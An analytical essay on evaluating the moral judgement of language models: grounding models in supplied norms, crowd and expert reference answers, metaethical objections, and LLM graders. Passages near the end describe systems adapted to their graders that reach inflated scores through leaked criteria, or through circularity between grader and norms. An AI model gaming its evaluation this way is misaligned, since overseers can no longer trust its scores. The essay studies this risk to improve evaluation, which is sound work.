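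Averaging stability and agreement into a single score puts the grounded model ahead, 85 to 84. If agreement counts for 60% of the score instead of half, the ungrounded model scores higher, 82.8 to 82. The ranking changes when the weight on agreement passes 5/9, and no fact about ethics determines what that weight should be.

Which model is better depends on its purpose. A hospital whose ethics committee spent a year agreeing on its norms would probably want the grounded model. The ungrounded model suits someone who wants to know how other people will see a quarrel. Anyone who wants to know what is right would be most interested in the 30 dilemmas where the norms and the crowd disagree, but the table gives no reason to side with either.

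### Replacing each norm with its opposite

If the experimenter replaces every norm with its opposite, the obedient model still scores 100% on adherence and stability, but its agreement with the crowd falls from 70% to 30%. As with an altered graph of facts, this drop shows that the model relies on the norms it is given.

Whether the model should follow the replacement norms depends on the purpose of grounding it. If the purpose is to apply the norms of different communities, the model passes, since one that followed only the norms it would have applied anyway would add nothing for a community that disagrees with it. But the model fails badly if the purpose is sound advice, because it would excuse a man who hits his partner if somebody had entered a norm that permits it, even through a typing error or a malicious edit.

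*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), surveys 69 papers that test the ethics of language models. The researchers use "steerability" to mean the ability to adjust a model's moral outlook while it is in use, and they want it only within commonsense bounds. Only 13 of the 69 papers test steerability.

One could build those bounds into the test by sorting the norms before reversing them. Some opposites are norms that a reasonable community might hold, such as "decide about your own career and tell your partner afterwards". Others, like the one about hitting a partner, are indefensible. A good model would follow most of the defensible opposites and almost none of the indefensible ones. A single average can't distinguish such a model from a bad one. If the groups are equally large, a model could score 50% by following the right half, the wrong half, or norms chosen at random.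 Sorting the norms is a moral judgement, so the experimenter should publish how they were sorted.

"Opposite" is also ambiguous. The opposite of "you should consult your partner" could be "you needn't consult your partner" or "you shouldn't". A narrator who decided alone did nothing wrong under either principle, but one who asked first did wrong only under "you shouldn't". An experimenter who uses "you needn't" and expects every verdict to reverse will underestimate how closely the model follows the principle.

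### Crowds and surveys as the reference

The scores of 70% and 78% measure agreement with the crowd's verdict, which serves as the reference answer. Comparing verdicts with a reference is standard practice. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers do this, while 28 test consistency and only 10 check whether a verdict falls within a reasonable range.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) criticised this practice in a reply to the paper that introduced Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgements. Many of the judgements Delphi had learned to imitate weren't moral. For "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", its output was "It's bad", which is medical advice, since drinking soy milk wrongs nobody. For "drinking coffee if you're Mormon", it was "you shouldn't", which reports a religious rule. A model that disagreed with either answer would lose points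 for ethics.

Talat and colleagues also object to setting the right answer by a majority vote of three crowd workers. Averaging guesses works for the weight of an ox, as the statistician Francis Galton found, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral answers can't be checked this way, and majorities have held views that later generations found appalling, such as support for slavery.

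Delphi's developers defended it on the grounds that their data describe what people think rather than prescribe what anyone ought to do. Talat and colleagues reply that a system stops being descriptive once it gives verdicts on new cases, since "you shouldn't" is a prescription whatever its origin. They're right about Delphi's output. The defence does work for a test that openly asks what people think, such as "What would most readers of this forum say?" That question has a factual answer, and a model can get it wrong. The survey test of OG-MAR, the system with an ontology of values, was of this kind. But the defence fails if someone reports the result of such a test as a measure of moral judgement.

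Majority votes can produce reference answers that contradict each other. Snoswell and colleagues mention this problem, citing the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In an invented example, three raters all accept that a narrator is at fault if and only if he broke a promise and had no good excuse.

| Rater | Did he break a promise? | Did he lack a good excuse? | Is he at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
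| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each rater's answers are consistent, the three majority answers are inconsistent when taken together, so a model that matched all three would get full marks for agreement while contradicting itself.

A majority vote also hides how divided the raters were. If the 30 dilemmas in which the norms contradict the crowd were all split 51 to 49, the obedient model's 70% would count against it much less than if the crowd had been nearly unanimous. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes a classifier with an added component for each annotator's perspective, and reports that the annotators' disagreements formed patterns the classifier could learn. At least some of the disagreements were therefore not careless errors, which is a reason to keep the individual answers. Reporting agreement separately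 for divided and nearly unanimous cases would take little extra work.

### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

Even if crowd verdicts are a poor reference, a better one might exist. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that an ethics benchmark is impossible. A benchmark compares a model's output with a ground truth. Treating a moral verdict as ground truth assumes moral realism, roughly the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anybody thinks of them. It also assumes that we can find out which are true. Philosophers dispute these assumptions. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes and so can't be true or false, while others hold that all moral claims are false.

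LaCroix and Luccioni argue that dilemmas make particularly bad test questions because they have no right answer by design. Philosophers use them to bring out the conflict between theories. In one of the two best-known trolley cases, you can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing somebody off a bridge into its path. Some forms of utilitarianism recommend acting both times, but a Kantian would at least forbid the push, because it uses a person as a mere means.

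They add that a benchmark would fail even if realism were true, because the world contains endless rare situations that no dataset covers.

LaCroix and Luccioni go too far in calling an ethics benchmark impossible. Their argument about realism shows only that such a benchmark rests on a disputed assumption, not that the assumption is false. Their argument about rare situations applies equally to driving tests, which are still informative. These objections don't affect their practical advice to talk about values and specify whose they are. Others can check and criticise a result reported as "agrees with 70% of the verdicts of an American web forum", but not one reported as "70% ethical".

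### Experts and theories as the reference

Expert panels can write criteria for judging moral reasoning without fixing a correct verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 people trained in moral philosophy write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios, with about 23 criteria per scenario. A criterion might require an answer to identify a certain consideration or explain how two considerations interact. Each criterion has a weight, from −3 for a grave fault to +3 for something essential. To test whether the criteria favour a conclusion, other experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference, whereas a test with one correct verdict per case would have failed one argument in each pair.

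The wording of the criteria strongly affects the scores. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, checked 11,450 of the criteria against MoReBench's instruction that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. They judged that 44% were too specific and had them rewritten. With the same answers and grader, the new criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

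Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models are better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. That may be so, but making any test more lenient raises scores. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so either moral reasoning is easy for small models or the revised test no longer distinguishes good answers from adequate ones. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes to the test and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. Both were also among the models scored, although neither gained unusually much. As Zhu and Lazar point out, without scores for people doing the same task, nobody can tell whether 60% is poor or superhuman.

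A score is easier to interpret when the reference is an ethical theory. For 150 of the scenarios, Chiu and colleagues had experts write criteria strictly from within one of five theories, such as Kant's ethics of duty or Bentham's utilitarianism. A high score on the Kantian criteria means the model can reason as a Kantian would. The score still measures adherence, though to a theory instead of a rule of thumb, and doesn't measure whether the theory is correct.

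### Right verdicts and the reasons for them

Two people can agree that an act was wrong for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons for 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the questions. In one part of the test, each person or model that judged an act wrong also chose reasons from ten principles, such as harm or keeping promises. The paper defines overlap as the number of principles that both parties chose, divided by the number that either chose.

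| Pair compared | Average overlap in principles |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 |
| Two of the three leading models | 0.69 |

The similarity among the leading models is more striking than the gap between people and models, which Machidon and colleagues emphasise. People overlapped with each other only slightly more than with models, and the middle row also includes four weaker models. In the last row, the leading models resembled one another far more than people did, so a panel of several models is much less diverse than a panel of several people.

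Some philosophers and AI researchers want tests to examine the reasons behind a model's answers directly. They distinguish moral performance, or producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, or producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes a paper in *Nature* that recommends varying both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to your spouse is more acceptable if you're planning a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises the worry behind that paper as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments.

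*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides competence into five parts: noticing the relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. Models may already be fairly good at noticing relevant features. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), irrelevant changes to a case altered how many features eight models listed, but had little effect on the substance of what they listed.

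Grounding makes moral competence harder to test. If the prompt contains a norm about consulting your partner, a model can cite it as its reason, and we can't tell whether the model would have noticed the partner's interests without it. The experimenter should also check whether the model raises relevant considerations that the supplied norms leave out.

### What a triple leaves out

The triple (major decision, calls for, consulting your partner), from the small graph at the start, states a norm without its exceptions. It also doesn't record who holds the norm, or what to do when consulting your partner would mean breaking a promise to someone else. A reader in a culture where parents have the main say in such decisions might reject it outright.

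*Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for translating varied moral views and disagreements into a portable principle, a label, a score or an ordered list. Compression makes it possible to train and test models but limits the form disagreement can take, and a triple compresses a norm about as far as it can go.

Defenders of knowledge graphs can reply that this is a fault of bad graphs. An ontology can treat the norm as a thing in its own right, with a name and properties, as in this invented entry:

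| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Norm 12 | applies to | major decision |
| Norm 12 | calls for | consulting your partner |
| Norm 12 | has scope | couples who share a household |
| Norm 12 | has source | survey of 900 adults in Ohio |
| Norm 12 | has exception | escaping violence at home |
| Norm 12 | yields to | Norm 3 (keep medical confidences) |

A program can now apply the norm to Ana's job abroad but not to Tom, who is escaping violence. It can also use the source to omit the norm for a user whose community doesn't hold it. If consulting a partner would reveal a patient's illness, Norm 3 takes precedence.

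The reply shows that graphs can hold such information, but difficulties remain. First, the list of exceptions is never complete. Nobody thought to enter "your partner is in a coma", for example. Second, "yields to" ranks the norms permanently, while people usually weigh them case by case. A trivial confidence might matter less than emigrating with someone's children.

Retrieval software may still pick only the two rows about major decisions and consulting your partner, and leave out the exception because the question doesn't explicitly mention violence. The model would then receive a stricter norm than the graph contains. A system could avoid this by always retrieving all six rows together, and an experimenter could measure the benefit by comparing verdicts with and without the last four rows.

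### Language models as graders

Having people grade thousands of free-form answers is slow and expensive, so most recent studies use a language model instead. These model graders seem reasonably good at identifying which values an answer expresses. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's ratings about as well (0.75) as people's ratings correlated with each other (0.76). But in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), the correlation between grader and people on a similar task was only 0.48, so studies need to recheck a grader even if it worked well in an earlier study.

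Judging quality is harder, even for people. In the study with value profiles, people and the grader also rated how logical the answers were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.21 between the grader and a person and 0.10 between two people. Both figures are close to no agreement beyond chance. More specific questions help. When two experts judged whether answers met particular MoReBench criteria, their agreement was 0.75. The best model grader scored 77.5 out of 100 in its weakest category on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and wrongly credited criteria.

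Graders can also agree more than the question warrants. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares how 26 models and three human examiners graded 15 Thai law essays. Where the grading rules were explicit, all the graders largely agreed. Where the rules were silent, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and the models overwhelmingly adopted the one held by two of the three examiners. If an experimenter selects graders for their agreement with a human majority, the minority's reading may disappear from the scores, which would be a serious loss in ethics.

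Agreement between graders does not prove that they are accurate. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) gives the example of a grader that approves every answer, which is perfectly consistent but detects no violations.

A grader may also ignore the standard it is given. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that models often grade by their own interpretation of the criteria. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with factual questions by replacing the reference answers with wrong ones and telling 13 models to grade by the reference they received. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement matched the grader's own answer, so the graders were able to follow the instruction.

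Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such graders, but GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, so newer graders may apply a reversed norm accurately. Nobody seems to have tested this for ethics, where a grader might rightly resist a bad norm.

When a faithful grader sees the same norms as the model, its "ethics score" may measure adherence to those norms instead of ethics. Suppose a grader receives the 100 stored norms and marks a verdict as ethical if it fits them. The obedient model scores 100 and the ungrounded model scores between 48 and 92, although the crowd prefers the ungrounded model's verdicts. If the experimenter reverses every norm for both the model and the grader, the obedient model still scores 100.

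*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls such a feedback loop between grader and system "circularity", and it can be severe. In *Insider Knowledge* (2026), Dietz, Li and colleagues deliberately adapted a question-answering system to its grader and got near-perfect scores when parts of the test, such as the points a good answer should contain, leaked to the system or were predictable. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes inflated scores when the grader is related to the model that wrote the training data. The same could happen if one model wrote the norms and then graded the answers.

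For factual reports, *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) found that combining a grader from a different model family with checks against source documents protected against circularity. An ethics test can use a different model family just as easily, but checking against documents is a problem. A source document can show that a factual answer is false, but the obvious documents for checking grounded ethics are the norms themselves.

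*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* compares versions of an advice system with and without a store of ethical principles and earlier reasoning. The version with several models and the store had the highest average scores for consistency, justifiability and alignment with norms, while a single agent scored highest for sound procedure. A measurement agent inside the system gave all these scores, so without outside graders it is hard to tell whether the advice improved or just came to resemble what the system rewards.

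An experimenter can reduce the risk by hiding the supplied norms from the grader, having people grade a sample of the answers, and recording their disagreements. It would also help to include some answers of known quality, as in the check of the medical grader. The most useful of these would be an answer that faithfully applies an indefensible norm, because high marks for it would show that the grader is measuring adherence to the norm.
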